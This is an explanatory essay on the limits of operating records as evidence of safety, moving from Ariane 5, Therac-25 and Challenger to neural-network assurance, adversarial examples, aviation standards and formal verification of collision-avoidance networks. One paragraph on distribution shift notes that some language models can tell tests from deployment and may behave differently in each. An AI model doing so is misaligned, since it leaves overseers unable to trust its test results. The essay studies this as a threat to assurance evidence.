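*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) traced the loss to a routine that aligned the inertial reference units before launch. On Ariane 4, engineers had let this routine run for 50 seconds, starting just before lift-off, so that they could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. It therefore kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, when its results were meaningless. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would share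 the same software.

The routine calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The software's designers had identified seven variables that might be too large for this conversion. They protected four and left three unprotected, including this one, partly to limit the load on the processor. They reasoned that each of the three had either a physical limit or a large safety margin.

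On Ariane 4 this variable could not exceed its limit, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster, and the conversion failed. The processor then shut down, as the specification required after any such error. The backup unit had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

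With 57 successes and no failures, the 95 per cent upper limit on the probability of failure is about 5 per cent per launch. Failure was certain on the new trajectory. The fault had been present on the earlier flights, but nothing in an Ariane 4 launch could trigger it.

Engineers could have found the problem by comparing the limit on one variable with the planned trajectory. But the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so nobody tested the unit against it. The full-system simulations used a software model in place of the real units, partly because the project considered the units already qualified. The Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have revealed the failure. It also wanted every mission-critical device's specification to state its operating limits, which would let engineers check whether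 an old record applies to a new use.

### The Therac-25 and the missing interlocks

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, according to *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993). Some of them died. The machine could treat patients directly with a weak electron beam, or produce X-rays by firing a far stronger beam at a metal target. The strong beam was extremely dangerous without the target in place. If an operator corrected the treatment settings quickly, the software could miss part of the change, and the strong beam could then come on without the target.

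Some of the Therac-25's code came from earlier machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20. The Therac-20 also had hardware interlocks, which could stop the beam whatever the software commanded. Leveson explains in *Safeware* that the Therac-25's designers relied on the computer instead of duplicating all of these interlocks. After the Therac-25 accidents, a bug related to one of them was found in the Therac-20, where it had not caused overdoses because the interlocks kept the beam off.

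An interlock can make an operating record misleading. Suppose the software commands a dangerous beam once in 10,000 treatments, and the interlock fails to stop one such command in 1,000. Patients then receive an overdose once in 10 million treatments. A record of 100,000 treatments would include about ten dangerous commands but almost certainly no injuries. If a designer moves the same software to a machine without the interlock, the overdose rate rises a thousandfold. The old record could support a claim about the software only if someone had logged each interlock activation and investigated its cause.

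Failures of the Therac-25 itself also went uncounted. Leveson and Turner write that two overdoses in 1985, at Kennestone and Yakima, were not acknowledged as machine malfunctions until people understood the later accidents. Between them, an overdose at Hamilton led the manufacturer to modify the machine. Anyone counting acknowledged malfunctions at the end of 1985 would therefore have found one instead of three, and calculated an upper limit on the failure rate of 4.7/t instead of 7.8/t.

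Another fault depended on stored data. The software added one to a one-byte counter on each pass through the set-up routine and skipped a safety check whenever the counter was zero. One byte holds only 256 values, so the counter returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator started the next step at that moment, the machine could fire with its parts in the wrong position.

### Challenger and damage counted as success

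On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint between two sections of a solid-fuel booster, and hot gas escaped through it. *An Accident Rooted in History*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, describes how NASA and Thiokol, which built the boosters, came to accept damage to these rings.

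Thiokol had based its design on the Titan III rocket, one of the most reliable solid-fuel rockets ever produced. NASA cited Titan's success in 1982 to justify continuing to fly with the joint. But on Titan, tightly fitting insulation was meant to hold back the gas before it reached the O-ring. The shuttle's rings had to withstand most of the pressure themselves, with only putty in front of them. A 1977 test had also shown that the shuttle joint opened under pressure, though its designers had expected it to close.

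The designers did not expect hot gas to touch the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded one of them to a depth of 0.053 inches. Later flights caused more damage, and managers responded by raising the amount they considered acceptable. In March 1984 they recorded that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches and that a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in a laboratory. They concluded that the problem need not delay any launches.

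In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman criticised a similar argument about an earlier flight. Gas had eroded a ring to a third of its radius, and an experiment had shown that a ring failed only when cut to a depth of one radius. Officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that a safety factor allows for unexpected loads on a part that is working as designed. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. The rings were not designed to erode, so the erosion was evidence that nobody understood the joint. Without that understanding, officials had no grounds for ruling out three times as much damage on the next flight.

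NASA's engineers had a mathematical model of the erosion, but they had fitted it to data on a similar material. Some data points lay at twice the predicted value and others at half, so Feynman considered erosion of twice the prediction quite possible from this uncertainty alone.

The conditions also varied between flights. Technicians checked each joint for leaks with compressed air, and from early 1984 they used a higher pressure, which probably blew more holes in the putty. Inspectors found O-ring damage in the joints between booster sections on only one of the first nine flights, but on more than half of the flights after the change.

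Temperature was another difference. Challenger's joints were at about 31 °F, while the coldest on the 23 earlier flights from which NASA recovered the boosters were at 53 °F. The Presidential Commission's data show that hot gas had affected the rings between booster sections on all four flights with joints colder than 65 °F, but on only three of the 19 warmer flights. When the Commission plotted only the affected flights, which ranged from 53 to 75 °F, temperature seemed unimportant. The pattern appeared when it added the unaffected flights, which were all at 66 °F or above. Thiokol's engineers had advised against launching below 53 °F, but their managers overruled them, and the Commission found that the people who made the final decision did not know about the engineers' original advice.

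Before the Challenger accident, the shuttle had completed 24 flights without losing a vehicle. Based on that record, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the chance of losing a shuttle is about 12 per cent per flight. A shuttle with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster on each flight would have had a 79 per cent chance of completing all 24 safely. Feynman found that working engineers estimated the risk at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expect to lose one. In an earlier study of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. NASA officials dismissed such comparisons because those rockets carried no crew. The shuttle eventually flew 135 times and suffered two fatal disasters, a rate close to the engineers' estimate.

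Feynman made his own estimate for the main engines. They had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one new kind of failure in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission used each engine for about 500 seconds, so this gave a probability of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, excluding known problems.

A record can improve because the definition of failure changes, as happened with the engines' turbine blades. The FAA counted a cracked blade as a failure. NASA came to count only a blade that had broken completely, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman accepted that this might be safe if cracks always grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them in time, but he doubted that anyone knew they did. Cracks had appeared after as little as 1,150 seconds at full power, although NASA allowed the blades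 to run for 1,375 seconds.

### Stepwise improvement

Part of a design's operating record can carry over to a new version if engineers change only a little at a time. In Littlewood and Strigini's account of conventional machines, engineers redesign the weakest part of a proven product, test the new part, and use a simple model to show that the whole product has improved. They then leave the product in service long enough to build up a record before making the next change.

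Suppose a pump fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and 60 per cent of the failures come from one bearing. If tests show that a new bearing fails a third as often, the pump's failure rate should fall to 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Engineers need new evidence only for the bearing, because the old records still apply to the other parts. This holds only if the new bearing does not put more load on those parts. Littlewood and Strigini warn that strengthening one part of a structure can redirect strain to another part that cannot withstand it.

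The effects of a software change can be harder to trace. Feynman thought highly of the checks on the shuttle's flight software and opposed a proposal to reduce them, because even a small change in one part of a program can cause errors in another. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that in some large systems, repairs eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. They recommend keeping the interactions between parts few and simple, for example by running separate functions on separate computers.

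An old record also helps only if the new product is similar enough to the old one. Engineers can calculate how much a difference between two metal brackets matters, but Littlewood and Strigini know of no accepted measure of similarity for software. They ask how similar, if at all, building an automatic landing system is to building a fly-by-wire system, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. Counting changed lines of code would not answer this, because the guidance software that failed on Ariane 5 was, by that measure, almost identical to the version that had worked on Ariane 4.

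Even if an assessor could establish similarity, a short list of successful products would provide limited evidence. Littlewood and Strigini show that for an observer with no prior knowledge, n successes in n projects give a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next project will succeed. After ten successes, the probability is 11/12, or about 92 per cent.

Daniels and Tudor argue that aviation now has a much longer record of this kind. They write that in nearly 30 years, no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed under DO-178B, or its successor DO-178C, failed to implement its requirements correctly. That is good evidence about coding mistakes, but not about wrong requirements. Wrong requirements contributed to the 737 MAX crashes and, as Daniels and Tudor note, to an Airbus A320 running off the end of a runway in Warsaw in 1993. The record also comes from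 programs that people wrote and checked against explicit requirements, so it offers little support for software developed in another way.

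## What is missing when the controller is a trained neural network

A neural network runs as software, so it has the problems that all software has. Software has no single quantity equivalent to stress in a metal bracket, and a small difference in the input can completely change the output. Aviation has developed ways to use software despite both problems. We can compare a bracket, a conventional program and a trained network point by point to find out which problems are new.

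| | Metal bracket | Conventional program | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required behaviour | Carry a stated load | Written requirements | Examples, with a partial description |
| Cause of failure | A crack grows under repeated stress | An input triggers a design fault | The learned function is wrong for some inputs |
| Effect of slightly different conditions | Small and calculable | Sometimes large | Sometimes large |
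| What engineers can inspect | Material, shape, cracks | Code linked to requirements | Weights with no stated purpose |
| Identical copies | Different lifetimes | Fail on the same inputs | Fail on the same inputs |
| Effect of a modification | Usually local | Traceable with effort | Any output may change |

Development assurance under DO-178C depends on complete written requirements, code that engineers can link to those requirements, and changes whose effects they can trace. Unlike a conventional program, a neural network has none of these.

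A network can be easier to justify in one respect. Pai (2025) points out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that a network that has stopped learning always gives the same output for the same input, and that a simple one stores nothing between inputs. Such a network therefore has no counter that could overflow after 200 days, although the software around it might have one.

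### What is a pedestrian?

A car must not hit pedestrians, so its builders need to define "pedestrian". *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) treats this as an open problem. The dictionary definition it quotes, "a person going on foot", leaves out someone in a wheelchair. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) write in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that there is evidence that rules can only partly define human categories like this one, and that people also need examples. This is a reason to train a network, since engineers who could write the complete rule could program it instead.

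Published safety cases tend to rely on examples to define what the network must recognize. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which covers an emergency braking system, requires the network to identify pedestrians "in all valid scenarios" when the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, but the requirement does not define a pedestrian.

The National Academies committee concludes that a specification made of examples will always be incomplete, because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on assuming that an input between two training examples should get a response between theirs. But the training examples for a category may share a feature that is irrelevant to it. *PCICF* (2025) cites an ISO 21448 example in which a detection algorithm ignores a skateboarder moving faster than the pedestrians in its training data.

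Uncertain classification contributed to a death on 18 March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car hit a woman walking her bicycle in Arizona. In the timeline Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce, the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. The classification then changed between "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" and "unknown", but was never "pedestrian", so the car never determined where she was heading. Bloomfield and Rushby blame an especially poor method of combining sensor data. They add that current methods are better, but that nobody knows how to assure them either.

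A pedestrian detector usually has neither a specification nor a program that people can read. Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much each problem matters under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for automotive electronics and software. They listed the verification and testing methods that the standard recommends for software, and weighted each by the strength of the recommendation. Without a specification, only about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods can still be used, even if people can read the program. With a specification but an unreadable program, 97 per cent of the testing methods can still be used, but only 26 per cent of the verification methods.

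A partial specification can recover some of this. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) suggests listing the features that could affect whether a pedestrian is detected, such as posture, clothing, lighting and how much of the person is hidden. Engineers can then check whether the training data cover each combination. They still have no written rule for deciding whether a new image contains a pedestrian, so a person has to judge each one.

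### One event in the fault tree

Engineers can calculate the failure rate of a flight-control channel from the rates of its sensor, power supply, processor and connector. A network's weights do not break, and many of them contribute to every output, so no weight has a failure rate. Conventional software has no such rates either, and standard practice leaves its errors out of the fault tree. But engineers can divide a conventional program into parts with stated purposes and check each part separately.

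Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, puts the whole network into the fault tree as a single event. Its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs that the network gets wrong:

P(failure) = Σ P(x), over every input x that produces a wrong output

His example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. A camera supplies 12 images in the time available, and the system reports a sign if the network finds it in at least six of them. The system is allowed to miss a sign on no more than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. If the network misses the sign in 10 per cent of images, and the misses are independent, the chance of seven or more misses is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, which meets the target.

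But successive images of the same sign look alike, so a network that misses the sign in one image will probably miss it in the next. In the extreme case, the network misses one sign in ten in all 12 images and finds the others in every image. Its error rate per image is still 10 per cent, but the system now misses one sign in ten, about 2,000 times as many as the calculation predicted.

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent. He assumes independence only to set requirements, and says that testers must verify the finished system with realistic, related images. They therefore have to count sign encounters rather than individual images. By the 3/t bound, they would need about 15,000 encounters without a miss to support the target with 95 per cent confidence.

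### Small changes that flip the output

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network get it wrong. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes a network that correctly classifies 94.78 per cent of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. When an attacker may change each colour value by up to 3 per cent of its range, the network's accuracy falls to zero.

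Part of the explanation is that many small effects add up. Each CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose changing any one number by the permitted amount moves the network's score for "cat" by 0.001. An attacker who chooses the direction of every change can move the score by about 3. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by only about 0.06. Testing with random noise can therefore miss a weakness that is easy to find with a deliberate search.

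Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric explanation for networks' vulnerability to attacks. They estimate that the images a standard network confidently assigns to a class vary in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, whereas natural photographs of one class vary in only about 10 to 20. The images the network confidently classifies as cats therefore fill so much of the space that some lie very close to any photograph of a dog. Among 18 networks, those whose confidently classified images varied in fewer dimensions tended to resist attacks better. This correlation supports the hypothesis but does not prove that the geometry causes the vulnerability.

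Training on adversarial examples makes a network more resistant to attack but less accurate on normal images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 98 networks trained to resist this kind of attack on CIFAR-10. The most resistant one classifies 93.6 per cent of normal images correctly, but only 75.28 per cent under attack. The best ordinary network reaches 99.5 per cent on normal images, so the resistant network makes about 13 times as many mistakes on them.

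A wrong classification does not always make the whole system fail. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published methods for hiding stop and speed-limit signs from four production car models. The methods had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of method, sign and car, although some functions failed every time. A likely reason is that these cars keep a recognised sign in memory until they pass it, so an attacker has to hide the sign throughout the approach.

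The same memory makes the car easier to fool with a false sign, because the car needs to accept the sign only once. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), researchers drove two production cars past manipulated signs, and the attack succeeded in 97 per cent of runs. An operating record provides little protection against such attacks, because an attacker picks inputs that cause failures. A past failure rate is a reliable guide only if future inputs come from the same distribution as past ones.

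### Conditions outside the training data

Performance can also drop without an attack because of *distribution shift*, a mismatch between the data used to train a network and the data it receives in service. The National Academies committee gives three causes. The training data may leave out part of the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. The data may come from a simulator that differs from reality, or rare situations may become more common.

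Training makes rare situations especially risky because it minimises the average error, which falls most when the network improves on common cases. Suppose a network misreads 0.1 per cent of daytime images and 20 per cent of rainy night images, which make up only 1 per cent of the total. Its overall error rate is about 0.3 per cent. If an operator moves the cars to a city where rainy night images make up 20 per cent of the total, the rate rises to about 4.1 per cent, although the network has not changed.

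A conventional program also depends on its operational profile, but the Ariane 5 software had a written limit that engineers could have checked, and a network has none. Sinha and colleagues' hill-climbing controller occasionally failed when the car started with a small speed, and an engineer could not have foreseen this by reading the controller's weights.

A car could in principle refuse to drive when conditions are unfamiliar, but the National Academies committee warns that detecting such conditions may itself depend on a neural network. Networks tend to learn only the features they need for their training task, so they can miss a new kind of object that differs in other features. Developers can test a detector on unusual objects they already know about, but they can't check before deployment whether those objects resemble the ones the detector will encounter later.

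Some large language models can often tell whether they are being tested or deployed, and a model that can tell may behave differently in the two cases. If it does, even a long record of good test results would be weak evidence of how it behaves in real use. Conventional software can also behave differently during tests if someone programs it to, as Volkswagen did to reduce its diesel engines' emissions during official tests. In a trained model, the difference could arise without anyone intending it. For a small steering network, the more likely problem is that simulated images differ from real ones in ways that affect its output.

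### Networks with the same score

Many different settings of a network's weights can fit the same training data. Training usually starts from random weights, so two runs can produce different networks, and a test using data from the same source as the training data may not reveal the difference. Researchers call this problem *underspecification*.

The National Academies committee mentions a network for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. If all the bears in the test photographs stood in snow, this network could score as well as one that had learned the animals' shapes, but only the second would recognise a bear in summer. Testers can look for such shortcuts by changing the backgrounds, but only if they suspect that the background matters.

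Systems with similar average scores can have very different measured failure rates. Sinha and colleagues' two racing controllers had almost the same average score but different rates of disastrous races. The CIFAR-10 networks differ even more. The ordinary network and the most attack-resistant one score within about a percentage point of each other on normal images, but under attack only the resistant one classifies any images correctly. Researchers had deliberately trained it to resist attacks, but you could not tell this from the scores on normal images.

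A good score can also hide a mistake in the training program. In *Distortion and Faults in Machine Learning Software* (2019), researchers inserted a bug into a program that trained a network to recognise handwritten digits. The resulting network was about as accurate as one from a probably correct program. The paper raises the question of whether such a fault can be observed in the finished weights.

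### Shared errors and retraining

Every car in a fleet normally runs the same network. If a city introduces a new style of road marking that the network misreads, every car may misread it from the first day. Human drivers are less likely to all make the same mistake at once. Conventional software can also fail identically in every car, and the usual defence is to add a different kind of system that can catch its errors.

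Two networks do not necessarily provide that difference. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which AI agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their failure probabilities gave the wrong probability of joint failure. Networks trained by different teams can also share weaknesses. Wang and colleagues designed their attacks using publicly available networks, without access to the cars' software, and a few still worked on the cars every time.

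When a fleet reveals an error, the builders usually collect more examples and retrain the network. According to the National Academies committee, systems that operate among the public need this continually because they will keep encountering new kinds of vehicles and objects. But retraining can adjust any of the weights, so it can also change responses unrelated to the error. Suppose the old network gets 100 of 10,000 test images wrong and the new one gets 80 wrong. The new network may have corrected 60 old mistakes and introduced 40 new ones. If one of the new mistakes involves a child at a crossing, the new network could be more dangerous even though it makes fewer mistakes.

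Engineers who replace one bearing in a pump can still rely on the operating records of the other parts. They cannot divide a retrained network into changed and unchanged parts. Pan and colleagues treat retraining as a repair and say that the evidence for a system's reliability expires when the model changes.

Frequent updates therefore leave little time to build a record. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive eight hours a day and receive a new network every six weeks. Each version accumulates 336,000 hours, which supports a claimed failure rate of about 9 × 10⁻⁶ per hour if there are no failures. The road target is about 90 times stricter. The fleet would need about 89,000 cars to support that target before the next update. Builders can use the old record only if they have reason to believe that the new network is at least as safe, and a better average score is weak evidence of that.

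### What interpretability research can explain

*Interpretability* research tries to work out how a network produces its outputs. For example, a researcher can record how the network's artificial neurons respond to thousands of images, find a group that responds to wheels, and then suppress that group to test whether the network needs it to recognise cars. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2025 that researchers had made progress in linking learned concepts to particular groups of neurons, but were still some way from the understanding that assurance requires.

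An engineer who understands metal fatigue can calculate a part's life under a load that nobody has tested, but someone who has found a network's "wheel" neurons doesn't know how they will respond to a wheel half covered in snow, or whether the network can recognise a car without them. Even an explanation that covered 99.9 per cent of a network's decisions could miss the ones that cause an accident once in 10 million hours.

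For now, interpretability is more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. A tool that highlights the parts of an image behind a decision could reveal that a bear detector depends on snow, much as an FMEA identifies a single failure mode. But it can't show that there are no other such problems. Models that write out their reasoning don't solve this either. Pan and colleagues warn that the written steps may not match the process that produced the answer, even when the answer is correct.

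Better interpretability would still be valuable, partly because it could make up for a missing specification. Salay and Czarnecki point out that everyone is an expert on recognising pedestrians. If people could follow a detector's logic, they could spot bad reasoning without a written definition of a pedestrian.

### Can a network earn prior confidence?

Conservative Bayesian inference supports a stronger conclusion from a test record by using q, the probability that a system has no dangerous faults. For a neural network, the value of q depends on what counts as a fault.

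A fault in a neural network could mean a mistake in the training program or the data. Engineers can look for such mistakes with conventional methods, but a network can give wrong answers even if its training contained none. If a fault instead means any input that the network gets wrong, a perception network almost certainly has faults. The most resistant CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 6.4 per cent of normal images, so q, the probability that it has no faults, is zero.

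The most useful definition covers only errors that would make the complete vehicle fail dangerously. A car that misses a pedestrian in one image may still detect her in the next, so q could be above zero. To justify a value for q, the builders would need evidence that no realistic sequence of images leads to a dangerous failure. For conventional software, that evidence comes from checking the code against requirements, but little of a neural network can be checked this way.

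A builder could instead point to the good operating records of earlier networks developed by the same process, as Strigini and Povyakalo suggest for conventional software. Underspecification weakens this argument, because the same data and training method can produce networks that fail at different rates.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that engineers cannot analyse a large network and can test it in only a small fraction of the situations it could meet, so neither method can provide strong assurance. They also see a more basic problem in perception, where a network has to work backwards from an image to the objects that caused it, which is inherently difficult. They suggest research into systems that predict what the sensors should detect and treat a large prediction error as a warning.

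Pan and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that established reliability methods still apply to AI systems if engineers reinterpret the terms. An FMEA would list the ways a model can go wrong, and an accelerated test would use altered or hostile inputs in place of heat. Such tests can find weaknesses quickly, but converting their results into a failure rate is much harder. Nobody has a way to convert results on heavily distorted images into results in ordinary fog, as engineers can convert weeks in an oven into years of use.

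The National Academies committee takes a position between these. It finds that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards, partly because they rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events. It proposes dividing the operating conditions into scenarios, setting an accuracy target for each, and collecting enough training data to meet it. This would keep training from raising a network's average accuracy by lowering its accuracy in rare scenarios. Assessors could also check separately whether the network meets each target, but a scenario missing from the list would remain untested.

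The case for prior confidence is strongest for small networks with few inputs. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that mathematical methods can verify some of these, but not networks large enough to interpret a road scene.

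## Evidence about the network itself: development rules, formal verification and testing

A builder who wants justified prior confidence in a neural network needs evidence beyond its record of use. Aviation regulators are drafting rules for developing networks, computer scientists are proving mathematical properties of finished ones, and reliability engineers are estimating error rates separately for each situation. So far the best results are for small networks and for functions whose failure would not be catastrophic.

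### What EASA asks for

DO-178C requires developers to trace code back to requirements, which they can't do with learned weights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore asks for *learning assurance*, meaning evidence about the data, the training process and the finished network's performance. In a conference paper, EASA (2026) argues that a model's behaviour can't be separated from the data and learning process behind it.

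Pai's runway-sign detector warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. Its developers would first declare an operating domain, which covers conditions such as airport type, weather, lighting and taxiing speed. They would then explain how they collected, selected and labelled their images, and show that the images represent that domain. They would also need evidence of *generalisation*, meaning that the network performs well on inputs it has never seen. The usual evidence is its error rate on images kept out of training. Finally, they would test its robustness to disturbances such as glare or a dirty lens.

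This process can help developers specify a system more precisely. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) applied EASA's guidelines to airborne collision avoidance and defined the operating domain in more detail than others had for the same task.

EASA's rules are not yet final. The agency classifies AI systems by their level of human involvement. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems can act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no real-time human intervention. EASA's first regulatory proposal, published on 10 November 2025, covers only Levels 1 and 2. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposal applies to networks that learn from labelled or unlabelled data and leaves reinforcement learning for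 later. Reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and error and rewards good outcomes, is a common way to produce a controller.

In June 2026 EASA released a concept paper that extends its technical guidance to reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems. Concept papers are preparation for rules, and EASA (2026) invited comments on this one until 12 August. The November proposal is further along. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to individual areas of aviation.

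### An industry standard that stops at Level C

Manufacturers also need a detailed standard that does for learned components what DO-178C does for conventional software. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been working on one, ARP6983 / ED-324, since 2019. Their committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe the seventh draft, which covers only networks that learned from labelled examples and stopped learning before entering service.

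The draft also excludes software above Level C, which is software that could cause a hazardous or catastrophic failure condition. The committee set this limit because of the uncertainties of a new technology. The first issue of the standard therefore does not cover a network in sole control of an aircraft's pitch, where a failure could kill everyone on board.

Publication of the standard has slipped. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft and gives a target of 31 December 2026. A report on what the standard would need in order to cover reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

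Pai expects regulators to include in these rules a numerical limit on each learned component's failure probability, in addition to an assurance level. DO-178C sets no such limit. The limit would make it harder to treat a well-documented training process as proof of safety. But someone still has to show that the network meets the limit, and for catastrophic failures that is the original problem. Learning assurance also lacks the long record of airline service behind DO-178C.

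The International Organization for Standardization has published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in cars. In *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, a review from the European particle-physics laboratory, Fink, Adiego and colleagues count it among the few standards that address machine learning in safety-critical uses. IEC 61511, which covers safety systems in the process industry, does not yet consider neural networks for that role. Fink and colleagues report that, for high-risk systems, the new standards recommend *formal methods*, which use mathematical proof to show that a system has a precisely stated property.

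### Proving a property of a collision-avoidance network

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers calculated the best manoeuvre for a huge number of possible encounters and stored the results in a table of about two gigabytes, too large for some aircraft computers. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes.

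Each network has five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It has 300 artificial neurons and scores five possible pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. The system follows the advice with the lowest score.

These networks should never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and flying towards the drone. To prove this, researchers have to define those conditions with numbers. They required the distance to be between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, the other aircraft to be within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and flying almost directly towards the drone, and both aircraft to be moving at more than 950 feet per second. These limits allow infinitely many possible inputs, so testing cannot cover them all.

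A proof is possible because the neurons are simple. Each one adds its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. This function, called a *ReLU*, consists of two straight lines. Once we know which line each neuron is on, the network becomes a set of linear equations, and a computer can quickly check whether any input in the region breaks the property.

For example, a tiny network might have an input x between −1 and 1. One neuron computes max(0, x), another computes max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so adding the two ranges only shows that the sum is at most 2. If we treat x ≥ 0 and x < 0 separately, one neuron outputs zero in each case, so the sum is at most 1, which proves the property.

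Adding ranges is fast but can overestimate what the network might do. Splitting into cases is exact, but 300 neurons could require 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex, a solver that Stanford researchers published in 2017, avoided most of them. It first ignored the ReLU rule and looked for values that satisfied the linear equations. It then repaired the neurons that broke the rule, and split a neuron into two cases only when repairs kept failing. If it ruled out every possibility without finding an input that broke the property, this proved that no such input existed.

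Reluplex proved the head-on property for the networks that the property covers. It also checked a property that limits how the advice may change when the two aircraft are far apart in height, and found an input that made one network give the wrong advice. Both proofs and counterexamples are useful to a builder, since a counterexample identifies a specific fault to investigate. According to Fink and colleagues, the best current tools combine ranges, optimisation and case-splitting, and split only where the ranges are too loose to settle the question.

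### Adding the motion of the aircraft

Satisfying the head-on property is weak evidence that the drone will avoid a collision. Two aircraft at the same height, 1,800 feet apart and approaching at those speeds, would meet in less than a second. By then, the network's earlier advice matters much more than its current advice, and each piece of advice changes the positions that the network receives next. To show that the drone avoids a collision, researchers have to analyse the network together with the aircraft's motion. This is called *closed-loop verification*.

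For a collision-avoidance network, the analysis can work like this:

1. Divide the possible encounters into small cells, each covering a narrow range of distances, directions and speeds.
2. Use a verifier to find every piece of advice the network could give anywhere in each cell.
3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could reach a second later if they followed any of that advice.
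4. Repeat the third step for each later second of the encounter.

If no reachable cell contains a collision, the system is safe for the period the analysis covers. If one does, it may be a false alarm. Two states in the same cell might receive different advice, and the analysis allows every state in the cell to receive either, so it can include paths that no real aircraft would follow. Smaller cells reduce this problem but take longer to analyse.

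Fink and colleagues explain that most methods of this kind cover only a limited number of steps. Sometimes, proving a property of a single step is enough to guarantee safety forever. Suppose a network controls a cooling system that must keep a tank below 60 °C, and an analyst proves that the network's command lowers the temperature whenever the tank is between 55 and 60 °C. If the temperature can't rise by more than 5 °C in one step, a tank that starts below 55 °C can never reach 60 °C. A *barrier function* is a mathematical function that generalises this argument. Fink and colleagues say that finding a valid one for a large network is still an active research challenge.

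### From a proof to a probability

A collision-avoidance system can't guarantee safety against an aircraft that might turn towards it at any moment, so a useful analysis has to include how likely such a turn is. Researchers have done this for networks loosely based on the ACAS X family, to which ACAS Xu belongs. They start with the list of advice possible in each cell and add a probability for each way the encounter could develop. They then calculate backwards from the end of the encounter:

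Vₖ(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σ P(c′ | c, a) × Vₖ₋₁(c′)

Here Vₖ(c) is an upper limit on the probability of a collision within k steps, starting from cell c. A(c) is the set of advice the network could give in that cell, and P(c′ | c, a) is the probability that the encounter moves from c to cell c′ if the aircraft follows advice a. V is 1 for any cell that contains a collision.

Suppose the network might advise either a left turn or no turn in a particular cell. The chance of reaching a dangerous cell is 1 per cent with a left turn and 5 per cent without one. From that dangerous cell, the collision probability is at most 2 per cent. If every other outcome is safe, the overall collision probability is at most 0.02 per cent with the turn and 0.1 per cent without it. The analysis uses the larger limit, even if the network advises a left turn almost everywhere in the original cell.

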